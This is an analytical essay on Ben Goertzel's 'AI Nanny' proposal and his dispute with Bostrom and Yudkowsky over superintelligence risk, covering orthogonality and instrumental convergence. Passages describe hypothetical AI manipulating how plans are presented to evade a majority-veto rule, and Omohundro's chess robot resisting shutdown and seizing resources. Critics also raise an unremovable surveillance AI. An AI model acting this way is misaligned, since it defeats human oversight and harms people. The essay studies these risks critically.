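# Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" proposal and his critique of Bostrom's Superintelligence

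## What Goertzel proposed, and the debate he was answering

The AI Nanny is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, somewhat smarter than people, that would police dangerous technology for a limited time and then hand over control. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed it in 2011 as a way to hold back far more powerful machines until humanity understood them better. In 2015 he published a long reply to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced AI could end the human race. He also criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had made much the same case earlier and more bluntly. Although Goertzel had taken the dangers of technology seriously enough in 2011 to consider putting a machine in charge of the planet, he complained in the reply that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown catastrophe from AI to be possible and then talked as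 if they had shown it to be likely.

Goertzel had a stake in the debate because he was trying to build advanced AI himself, and any rule that slowed such research would have slowed his. Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, introduces him as chief executive of the software company Novamente and leader of OpenCog, an open-source AI project. He also knew his opponents well. He was an adviser to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on making advanced AI safe, and he endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

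### The vocabulary

Goertzel wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as trading currencies or ranking search results. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field.

The Singularity here means a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of AI designs a more capable one. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in 1983. Some versions add a second mechanism, increasing speed. Suppose each generation of machines takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that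 runs twice as fast. In ordinary time, the first step takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), grants that physics rules out an infinite progression, but still thinks both speed and intelligence might go far past the human level in a fairly short time.

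Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence whose goals reliably stay good for humanity while it improves itself. Building one requires both a statement of what is good for humanity and a way to preserve that goal while the machine rewrites its own workings. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) say in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that nobody had defined the term exactly.

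A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent that has one tries to get the highest score it can. In his *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the Nanny paper, Awret (2012) uses a fixed utility function to illustrate designs in which values are largely separate from intelligence. On that view, a machine can become more intelligent without its goals changing. The rival view is that a machine would revise its values as it reasoned.

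### Chalmers's argument and its escape clause

The Nanny paper was a commentary on Chalmers's article, and Goertzel framed it in Chalmers's terms. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

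1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So superintelligence will arrive before too long, unless a defeater gets in the way.

He sets the clock generously. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

For the first premise Chalmers offers two reasons. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour; and blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate design ought to manage it too, and faster. The second premise rests on the idea that people will probably reach AI by a method they can go on improving. A better learning algorithm yields a better learner. (Not every method is like this. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level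 intelligence, and nobody knows how to extend it to produce geniuses on demand.)

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The first machine above the human level surpasses its creator by some margin, and if each machine in the series can design a successor that surpasses it by at least that margin, a long enough series arrives at AI++. That condition is the doubtful part. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then to 2.5%, and so on, the process would level off roughly a fifth above where it began. Chalmers treats diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubts that returns would diminish so quickly. He argues that even the small gap in design ability between Alan Turing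 and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

The argument also does not need a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability would be enough, provided that gains in it lead to further gains and improve other abilities too. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, his reply to Bostrom, Goertzel (2015) singled out Chalmers for making this clear when earlier and more casual writers had not.

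In the phrase "absent defeaters", Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He does not define it as anything that would prevent a Singularity, because that would make his conclusion nearly empty. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters arise when those able to bring about the Singularity choose not to, or when somebody with contrary motives stops them. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to block AI, since blocking it at home would only raise the odds that a foreign power developed it first.

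Chalmers also saw that an AI+ might itself block a Singularity, either because people designed it not to want successors or because it had the power to prevent further progress. The Nanny deliberately combines these two possibilities. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel takes up Chalmers's suggestion that if a Singularity fails to arrive, the most likely reason is a motivational defeater, and describes one plausible way for that to happen.

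In Chalmers's scheme, the Nanny would block the step from AI+ to AI++. The Nanny is itself an AI+, so the first two premises have to come true before anyone can build it. Chalmers allows that a single AI+ that greatly valued making still greater machines might make a Singularity inevitable if it came first, but that other AI+ systems might restrain it if it came later. A Nanny therefore has to be in place before such a machine exists.

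### The order of the texts

The AI Nanny had a forerunner in the "AI Big Brother", one of two strong options for humanity that Goertzel set out in a February 2004 essay, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. The AI Big Brother would rule the human race with stability as its main goal, keep peace and prosperity, and guarantee that nobody created overly advanced, dangerous technologies. The other option, an "AI Buddha", would repeatedly improve itself until it was vastly superintelligent, guided by a principle of happiness, growth and choice. At that time, Goertzel tentatively preferred the AI Buddha.

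On 29 October 2010 Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on his blog, rejecting the Institute's view that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably end humanity. The dispute had begun when a post about his own AI project drew hostile comments from people influenced by the Institute. By April 2011 he was discussing a "nanny AI" in an interview with Michael Anissimov for *H+ Magazine*. In the comments on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* on the forum LessWrong, one reader sided with Anissimov in questioning Goertzel's confidence that he could design a working nanny AI, but conceded that it would probably take less understanding than a full Friendly AI.

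Goertzel then published the full statement, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, in *H+ Magazine* in August 2011, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reposted it on 5 September. The academic version appeared in January 2012 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 19, issue 1–2, pages 96–111). According to Awret, the guest editor, the symposium began with a conversation he had with Chalmers at a party after the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness. It grew to fill two issues. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 contributions and counted Goertzel's among the three that dealt mainly with how to handle a Singularity rather than whether one would come.

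Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and Goertzel's reply appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, volume 25, issue 2, dated December 2015 (another line on the journal's page gives volume 24, November 2015). By then Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all publicly voiced alarm, and Goertzel suspected that Bostrom's book had contributed to it. He had been writing mainly for fellow futurists in 2011, but was now arguing against a position that famous people held.

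### The design of the Nanny

The detailed specification comes from the 2011 essay. Goertzel presents it as a simplified sketch of a class of systems and expects any real Nanny to lack some of these features and include others not listed.

The AI Nanny's general intelligence would be somewhat above the human level, "as far above humans as humans are above apes". This puts it past AI+ on Chalmers's scale but well short of AI++, which is as far above humans as humans are above mice. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, online and in physical space. To act on what it saw, it would control a very large force of robots, including service and teacher robots, and be linked to home and building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars.

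Inside, the Nanny would have an explicit set of goals and a mechanism for selecting actions. The mechanism would choose whatever the system rationally calculated would best serve those goals. That is close to an agent with a utility function, although Goertzel gives no rule for weighing one goal against another when they conflict. He lists seven things the preprogrammed goals should include:

1. A strong inhibition against changing the preprogrammed goals.
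2. A strong inhibition against changing its own general intelligence rapidly.
3. A mandate to hand the world over, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself.
4. A mandate to help end human disease, involuntary death, and the practical scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. A mandate to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
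6. A strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand.
7. A mandate to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

None of the seven mentions the Singularity. The Nanny delays it by not making itself much smarter and by stopping anyone else from building something that could get in its way, until it hands over control. Goertzel accepts that limiting self-improvement has a drawback, since the Nanny could not use its own intelligence to become dramatically more intelligent, and he proposes the limit only for the length of its term.

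At the end of the term, the Nanny hands control to a more intelligent AI, not back to human governments. Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years "somewhat arbitrary" and says he chose it for convenience of discussion. His account of the limit is a little loose. "Within 200 years" allows an early handover, yet he accepts that if people learned to build a Friendly AI after only 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180. If the hard problems were still unsolved when the term ended, people could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

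Goertzel called the machine a nanny because its term would be limited. A nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves, and he wanted the machine to give humanity "a little breathing room" in the same way. He had come to the idea "gradually and reluctantly", and he agreed with critics who found it odious. He described the essay as a "call to brains", meaning that he wanted people to think about the Nanny and its alternatives before anyone set out to build one.

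Goertzel's design changed from one text to the next. In their February 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt describe an "AGI Nanny" with at least human intelligence. Its explicit goal is to prevent by force the premature creation of highly advanced AGI and other technologies that could set off a Singularity, including molecular nanotechnology and radical enhancement of the human brain. This version lifts its restrictions once people understand AGI design and ethics well enough, rather than on a set date.

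A larger difference is that the journal paper allows for a permanent Nanny, while the essay proposes only a temporary one. The paper's abstract describes a Nanny built "either to forestall Singularity eternally" or to delay it until humanity better understands how to bring it about in a positive way. In the essay, one of Goertzel's premises is that permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable. A Nanny that steps aside after 200 years would delay superintelligence beyond Chalmers's timetable, on which AI++ follows AI+ within decades, but superintelligence would remain the eventual outcome. A permanent Nanny would rule out that outcome, but it would have to keep up active prevention indefinitely, which Chalmers had doubted anyone could do.

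## Whether an AI Nanny could work: the argument and the objections

### The five premises

In the 2011 essay, Goertzel rests the case for the Nanny on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off disasters.
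4. A Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI, or any other technology, with a predictably high chance of launching a positive Singularity.
5. Permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable.

The first four are empirical and the fifth is a value judgement. Goertzel thought recent trends strongly implied the first three and called the fourth commonsensical, but he did not regard any of them as certain. He concluded that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. Whether anyone could succeed was a separate question, though he believed a serious collective effort might manage it in a couple of decades.

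He supported the second premise with a thought experiment rather than data. In it, a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training join terrorists who want to bring down modern civilization. He granted that such an alliance had no obvious reason to form, but asked how much harm it could do now and how much more in twenty years.

Goertzel came to favor an AI Nanny largely by ruling out the alternatives. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up particular dangerous lines of technology while the rest go ahead. Goertzel thought regulators were too slow for this, and that enforcement would get harder as destruction became easier. He doubted that the policy could work without some sort of Nanny to enforce it. The computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Bill McKibben wanted a much broader halt, but Goertzel thought they had no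 practical way to achieve it. He argued that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

Goertzel did not object to the aim of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, which he said would give "the best of both worlds" if it existed, but he thought nobody knew how to build one. It seemed to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas human-level AI and engineered organisms might need only a series of moderate breakthroughs and a lot of ordinary engineering. In that case, the dangerous technologies would arrive first.

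The premises compare how hard different things are to build, but do not address how likely a Nanny is to do harm once it is built. A malfunctioning machine in control of the world's robots could be worse than the terrorists it was meant to stop. Goertzel answered that the Nanny need only be better than the alternatives, not perfectly safe. That is a reasonable standard, but someone could accept all five premises and still think the Nanny fails to meet it.

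### Difficulty

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disputed the fourth premise. They argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI (reported in Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*). If so, a team able to build a safe Nanny would be close to being able to build a Friendly AI, and would have little reason to settle for the Nanny.

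Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted extracts from Goertzel's essay on LessWrong. In the highest-rated comment, Vladimir Nesov wrote that a Nanny seemed even harder than Friendly AI, because the usual difficulties applied with similar strength and the designers also had to get one specific wish right. He also worried that the proposal was vague enough for many AGI projects to adopt the label without changing anything they did. Another commenter, MinibearRex, argued that anyone able to program suitable goals into a smarter-than-human machine must already know how to state human morality in full. Such a machine could presumably also write another one smarter than itself, starting the process it was supposed to hold back.

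Goertzel had already heard the claim that a Nanny was harder to build than a self-improving AI that stayed Friendly, and he called it "wholly implausible". He argued that a Nanny was "merely" a very difficult, very large project in science and engineering, while keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement raised hard philosophical problems, and anyone who solved those would then face engineering problems that nobody could yet foresee. He added that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involved uncertainty that was probably irreducible.

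I think the two sides are addressing different parts of the problem. Goertzel is right that a Nanny that barely rewrites itself avoids much of the work of keeping its goals stable. But it still needs goals that are safe to give the most powerful agent on Earth, which was MinibearRex's concern. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) focus on the same concern in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They say the Nanny's goals would have to be precise enough for it to stop other AIs from taking control without harming human interests itself, and that it is unclear how much easier those goals would be to define than the goals of a less constrained AI. They concluded that the idea had promise but might not work.

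Goertzel thought that turning an AGI into a Nanny would probably not be much of an issue for designs with explicitly stated goals, such as his own OpenCog. He thought it could be more serious for a system copied from the human brain, because its designers would have only a weak understanding of its internal workings. He expected advanced AGI to come first from designs with explicit goals. The leading systems of late 2026 are instead large trained neural networks, and their developers do not write the goals in as a list. These networks are not close copies of the brain, but their developers also have only a weak understanding of their internal workings, so Goertzel's reassurance does not apply to them.

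A weaker Nanny might be easier to control. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels. The first and simplest is a worldwide surveillance system with little intelligence, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large international system that relies more on stored knowledge and models than on flexible reasoning, or perhaps a human mind copied into a computer and run at high speed as an "AI king". The third is a police force of many narrow AIs. The fourth and most intelligent is Goertzel's own version, which they think has exactly the same control problems as any other strong AI. A workable Nanny would have to be capable enough to control research everywhere but weak enough for people to control. Turchin and colleagues suggest that such a system might exist but don't show that it does.

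### Timing

Chalmers called Goertzel's proposal "certainly worth thinking about" but raised a worry that Goertzel had not considered. Even if a Nanny is feasible, it is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. He expected that by the time a Nanny exists at intelligence level n, somebody will have an ordinary AI at level n + 1, and the Nanny will be obsolete.

To use invented dates, suppose that ordinary AI reaches level 1 in 2040 and gains a level every two years. Suppose also that turning a system into a Nanny takes two years, because the team has to test the system's goals and connect it to surveillance networks and robots. A team that starts with a level-1 system in 2040 has its Nanny in 2042, just as ordinary AI reaches level 2. Waiting does not help, because a team that starts with a level-2 system in 2042 finishes in 2044, when level 3 arrives. If the levels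 come faster and faster, as they would in a Singularity, the Nanny falls further behind.

The result depends on how long the extra work takes. If it took only six months, the level-1 Nanny would be ready in the middle of 2040, eighteen months before any level-2 system. A team could also work more slowly and still finish first if it began far enough ahead of everyone else. Chalmers allowed for this when he suggested that a worldwide Manhattan Project for the Nanny, with far more resources than any rival, might avoid the problem. But he doubted that coordination on that scale was feasible, and he warned that a single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. He did not explain why, but presumably a worldwide project would gather the best knowledge in one place, and a breakaway group could take it.

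The objection is therefore strongest when the leading developers are close together. In the invented example, a company whose nearest rival was four months behind could not spend two years on a Nanny without that rival overtaking it. Chalmers's worry holds in a race that close unless the leaders pool their work.

Chalmers's conclusion that the Nanny would be obsolete is less secure. A Nanny already in charge of a worldwide robot force might well be able to shut down a somewhat smarter program confined to one data centre. Goertzel relied on a similar advantage when critics asked how the Nanny would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself, comparing the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison assumes that the Nanny is already in place and that only people are competing with it, but Chalmers was asking about the years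 before it is finished. Goertzel did not address that objection when he restated the proposal in 2015.

The problem may also be worse than Chalmers suggested. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged in their 2012 paper that a dramatically self-improving AGI might be easier to create than a more constrained Nanny. A reckless developer might therefore have less work to do than a careful one. Their concession is still consistent with the fourth premise, which compares the Nanny only with technology likely to produce a good Singularity.

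### Writing the goals

The most detailed criticism of the Nanny's preprogrammed goals came from the LessWrong commenter jimrandomh, in the thread Althaus started. He thought the proposal was better than any of Goertzel's earlier ones that he knew of, and that temporarily capping an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard during development and testing. But he thought a capped AI with full control of the world would raise most of the same safety problems as a full Friendly AI.

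One of those problems, raised by jimrandomh, is that values can drift even when the machine never modifies itself, because the world changes and so do the definitions the machine uses to interpret it. For example, the Nanny has a mandate to help end involuntary death. If people could copy their minds into computers a century later, the Nanny would have to decide whether deleting one of two copies counts as a death. The original programmers could not have settled that question by choosing their words more carefully, and the Nanny would act on whatever answer it reached. Goertzel had argued that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them, and that the saying about power corrupting describes human psychology rather than intelligent systems in general. He may be right, but jimrandomh's objection does not depend on the machine becoming greedy or rewriting anything.

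The rule against actions that a strong majority would oppose has a different weakness. As jimrandomh pointed out, people's objections depend heavily on how a plan is presented, which the AI could manipulate. It could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. Some plans might be too complicated for anyone to understand, and people might come to trust the AI so much that they stopped objecting to anything. Goertzel's design includes robot teachers, so the Nanny would also help form the opinions that are meant to restrain it.

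The AI Nanny would also have a mandate to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals. This mandate is the main remedy for mistakes in the other goals, but jimrandomh called it a security hole. A machine that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones, and it is very hard to build one that can tell them apart. He thought the rule might work if the Nanny listened only to a small group of exceptionally good thinkers who kept their sanity and values despite extensive aging, which would be difficult over a term of up to 200 years.

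He also noticed a conflict between two of the goals. The Nanny must prevent threatening technologies, but it must eventually hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which is a threatening technology and would need research and prototypes. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that the ban probably covered only unauthorized or unsupervised work. This reading removes the conflict, but it makes the Nanny the licensing authority for AI research, with great influence over what replaces it.

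Goertzel did not answer in the thread, but he had already called the exact specification of goals "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded, and then be closed-minded in pursuing its other goals and get them wrong. He also imagined somebody discovering a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took over, too late to undo it, and his only response was "Oops." His practical advice was to get a feel for how the system behaved before giving it too much power. That would help with early mistakes, but not with definitions that drift over a century or with a public that slowly stops objecting.

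### Legitimacy

Goertzel conceded that an AI Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anybody else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do today. He found both routes conceivable. He thought the world was moving unevenly towards unity, and that leaders would cooperate more readily once they saw how serious the risks were.

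Deploying an AI Nanny without permission is dangerous even if the machine works as intended. Turchin and colleagues point out that if an AI built in the United States acted to prevent the creation of another in China, international law might treat this as an act of war. A rival that learned of the plan might launch a nuclear strike before the AI was ready. They think a world government is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions, though countries might give up sovereignty to the United Nations after a visible disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure on a large scale.

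Goertzel also hoped that alarm would bring governments together, but his later work gives a reason to doubt that this would happen in time. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he and Pitt thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to the public and policymakers. Full human-level AGI might follow fairly soon after, but new arms control treaties would take considerably longer to negotiate.

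Some critics distrusted the Nanny's builders more than the machine, fearing that they might secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel replied that this would be risky for the builders, because anyone who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them to get it. This is a strange safeguard, since honest developers could be suspected too and would have no password to give up. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic development process, is better because outsiders could check the work, but it brings back the need for governments to cooperate.

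Even an honestly built Nanny might stay in power too long. In the thread that Althaus began, Richard Kennaway compared Goertzel's promise that the Nanny would rule "just for a while" with British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. The analogy is imperfect, because politicians choose to renew the tax, whereas the Nanny would be programmed to give up power. But Goertzel was open to a second term if the hard problems remained unsolved, and the grounds for it would be much the same as for the first.

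Some people simply found the idea odious, and Goertzel replied that government is odious too. He disliked bosses and bureaucracies, but he suspected that without governments, armed gangs would impose something worse. Stone Age people had managed without government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies, and he thought humanity had so far managed without a Nanny for a similar reason. He asked his critics for a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic. I find this persuasive as a case for some authority over dangerous technology. It is less persuasive as a case for the Nanny, because nobody could remove it during its term, whereas people can sometimes remove a bad government.

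### The police state and the vulnerable world

By 2015 Goertzel was using the Nanny as an argument against Bostrom. He complained that *Superintelligence* exaggerated the danger from AGI and played down the danger from other technologies, which AGI might help control. Intelligence agencies already collected far more video and audio than they could usefully scan, and he was unsure how much narrow AI would help them. Stopping all advanced technology would take a global police state, which he thought ethically questionable and unlikely to work.

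Goertzel then accepted that a Nanny would itself be "a kind of 'police state'", though one very different from those in history. It would combine the policing of dangerous technologies with compassionate ethics, an end to material scarcity and the rational pursuit of a good Singularity. He did not consider the argument conclusive, but he thought it had fewer and smaller holes than Bostrom's. He also suggested that something like a Nanny might emerge half-spontaneously from AI-powered sousveillance, in which ordinary people do the watching, as various groups pursued other aims. That would reduce the need for a single enormous project, but nobody would have chosen the Nanny's goals. For the deliberately built version, Goertzel assumes the compassionate ethics without saying how to get it, and jimrandomh and the others doubted that anyone could specify it.

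Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) took up the danger that had worried Goertzel. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, he argues, cities would not last long. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything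 at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

This is close to Goertzel's second and third premises, but with better definitions. Bostrom writes that a general defence against technologies that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the technology exists. The Next Web (2019) lists his four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, very effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Goertzel had dismissed restricting technology as impractical. His Nanny would provide the policing and much of the governance in a single machine.

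Goertzel makes stronger claims than Bostrom. He thought his premises were likely to be true and concluded that people should probably try to build an AI Nanny. Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not. He also does not treat surveillance as the obvious answer. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one commenter pointed out that Bostrom calls the protection surveillance offers a "considerable reason" in its favour, says this reason is only as strong as the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable is probable, and then discusses the downsides.

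Bostrom also describes partial measures that don't need a Nanny. For example, governments could require background checks in some biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. These measures closely resemble the selective relinquishment that Goertzel thought unenforceable. They would protect against only a limited set of dangers, but governments could start on them without first building a superhuman AI.

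## Goertzel against Bostrom on what a superintelligence would want

Bostrom's worry about AGI rested largely on what he thought a superintelligence might want, and Goertzel found that part of his case especially dubious.

### The six tenets

In his 2015 reply, Goertzel boils the view he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky down to six claims, "a bit crudely" by his own account:

1. Known physics very likely allows superintelligence.
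2. A very likely way to get there is to create machines that improve their own intelligence.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict what a self-improving, superhuman intelligence will go on to do.
4. If someone builds a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals and lets it modify itself freely, it will probably end up no longer pursuing those goals.
5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values.
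6. Quite likely this would end the human race, because such a machine would care about people no more than builders care about the ants under a construction site.

Goertzel tended to agree with the first four claims, and agreed partly with the fifth and "not so much" with the sixth, in which everybody dies. He pointed out that this put him very close to Bostrom by the standards of most people, who would doubt even the first claim.

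The fourth claim, which describes a machine losing a good goal, fits Yudkowsky better than Bostrom. Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent would normally try to keep its final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake, so he worries mainly about a machine that keeps a bad one. The two views are compatible, since an agent might want to keep its goals but lack the skill to do so while rewriting itself. Goertzel creates a problem for himself by accepting the claim, because he hopes that people will give AGI a good start in life, and that start matters less if the machine will probably abandon its original goals.

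According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, the danger Bostrom describes rests on three premises. They are that a superintelligence could bring every resource on Earth under its control, that its intelligence would not determine its final goals, and that it would probably want as many physical resources as it could get to reach those goals, whatever they were. The map describes the conclusion as "a plausible default outcome", which falls somewhere between possible and likely. Goertzel mostly leaves the first premise alone and attacks the other two, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis.

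### Orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His main reason for the thesis is that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. A machine needs the same ability to work out how to cure a disease as to work out how to make as many paperclips as possible, and the ability doesn't favour either goal.

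Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine could keep making paperclips even if it came to believe they were not worth making, because a strong enough standing desire could override its beliefs about value. If the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, the machine's beliefs alone would not make it stop, but Bostrom's argument does not need Hume to be right. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might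 not stay intelligent for long.

Goertzel objects to the words "in principle" in Bostrom's thesis. He points out that thermodynamics allows in principle that a person's head could reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, yet few people worry about it. He wants to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in practice. This objection limits how the thesis can be used but does not refute it. Bostrom had already conceded much of the objection in a footnote to the 2012 paper, where he says that he is claiming only logical possibility and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might not be easy.

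Goertzel also doubts that anyone can rank all possible minds on a single scale, and he suggests that some kinds of intelligence may suit some kinds of goal. If intelligence has no levels, Bostrom's thesis about every level of intelligence is hard to state. But Bostrom could instead say that for any mind that is good at planning, there could be another about as good with a different goal. Goertzel adds that some minds might be very bad at achieving certain goals, which is probably true, but a mind can still have a goal that it is bad at achieving.

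Only Goertzel's argument about stupid goals denies the thesis outright. He found it very unlikely that a massively superhuman mind would form around a goal as stupid as making paperclips. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debate the same point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, using the example of a superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel calls this goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, answers that it is stupid only to someone who wants something else.

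Goertzel then roughly defines a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it interacted freely with the universe and could revise its top-level goals as it learned. He suggests that because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, a real mind would run partly on processes that its goals do not control, and these might move it away from some goals and towards others. His intuition is that a superintelligence devoted to Mickey Mouse is impossible, but he admits that he has no rigorous argument for this. His point about computation is a decent reason to expect goals to drift, but not much of a reason to expect them to drift towards anything that people would find sensible.

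Goertzel's argument about pi, another of Bostrom's examples, is weaker. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he argues that calculating its digits may not need a superintelligence, so a superintelligence with that goal would very likely find the goal subverted and pursue something "less idiotic". A commenter pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on pi, proving theorems about it, inventing new algorithms and building special computers. These people presumably have other goals too, so they are not pure pi-maximizers, but they do show that intelligent beings can find a narrow subject interesting.

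In the same exchange Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the actual world the probability of a system having a given goal varies with its level of intelligence. This is compatible with orthogonality, because a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible but rare. It would be very good news if highly intelligent systems tended to have goals that were good for people, but Goertzel gave no evidence that they would.

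Some readers thought Goertzel had the burden of proof. One comment on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* argues that anyone who thinks an agent's power reveals something about its goals should defend that claim. Another tries to defend it by arguing that evolution and game theory favour cooperative systems over arbitrary ones. Who has the burden depends on how Bostrom uses the thesis. Mostly he uses it to warn that people "cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence will share the values they associate with wisdom, such as benevolence. That warning is justified if a superintelligence without those values is merely possible. But he also says that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is a claim about likelihood, and Goertzel was right to ask for evidence.

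### Instrumental convergence

Even someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goal may be able to predict some of the means it will choose. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would share certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Goertzel knew the paper well, having co-edited the conference volume that carried it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a short version of the argument, using a robot that wants only to play chess:

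1. The robot takes whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. One thing it can do is change its own software. A better learning algorithm would improve its play for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to improve itself.
3. A change that damaged its goal would do harm for just as long, so it has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is and to protect it.
4. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them.
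5. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. It therefore has a reason to acquire them, and no particular reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

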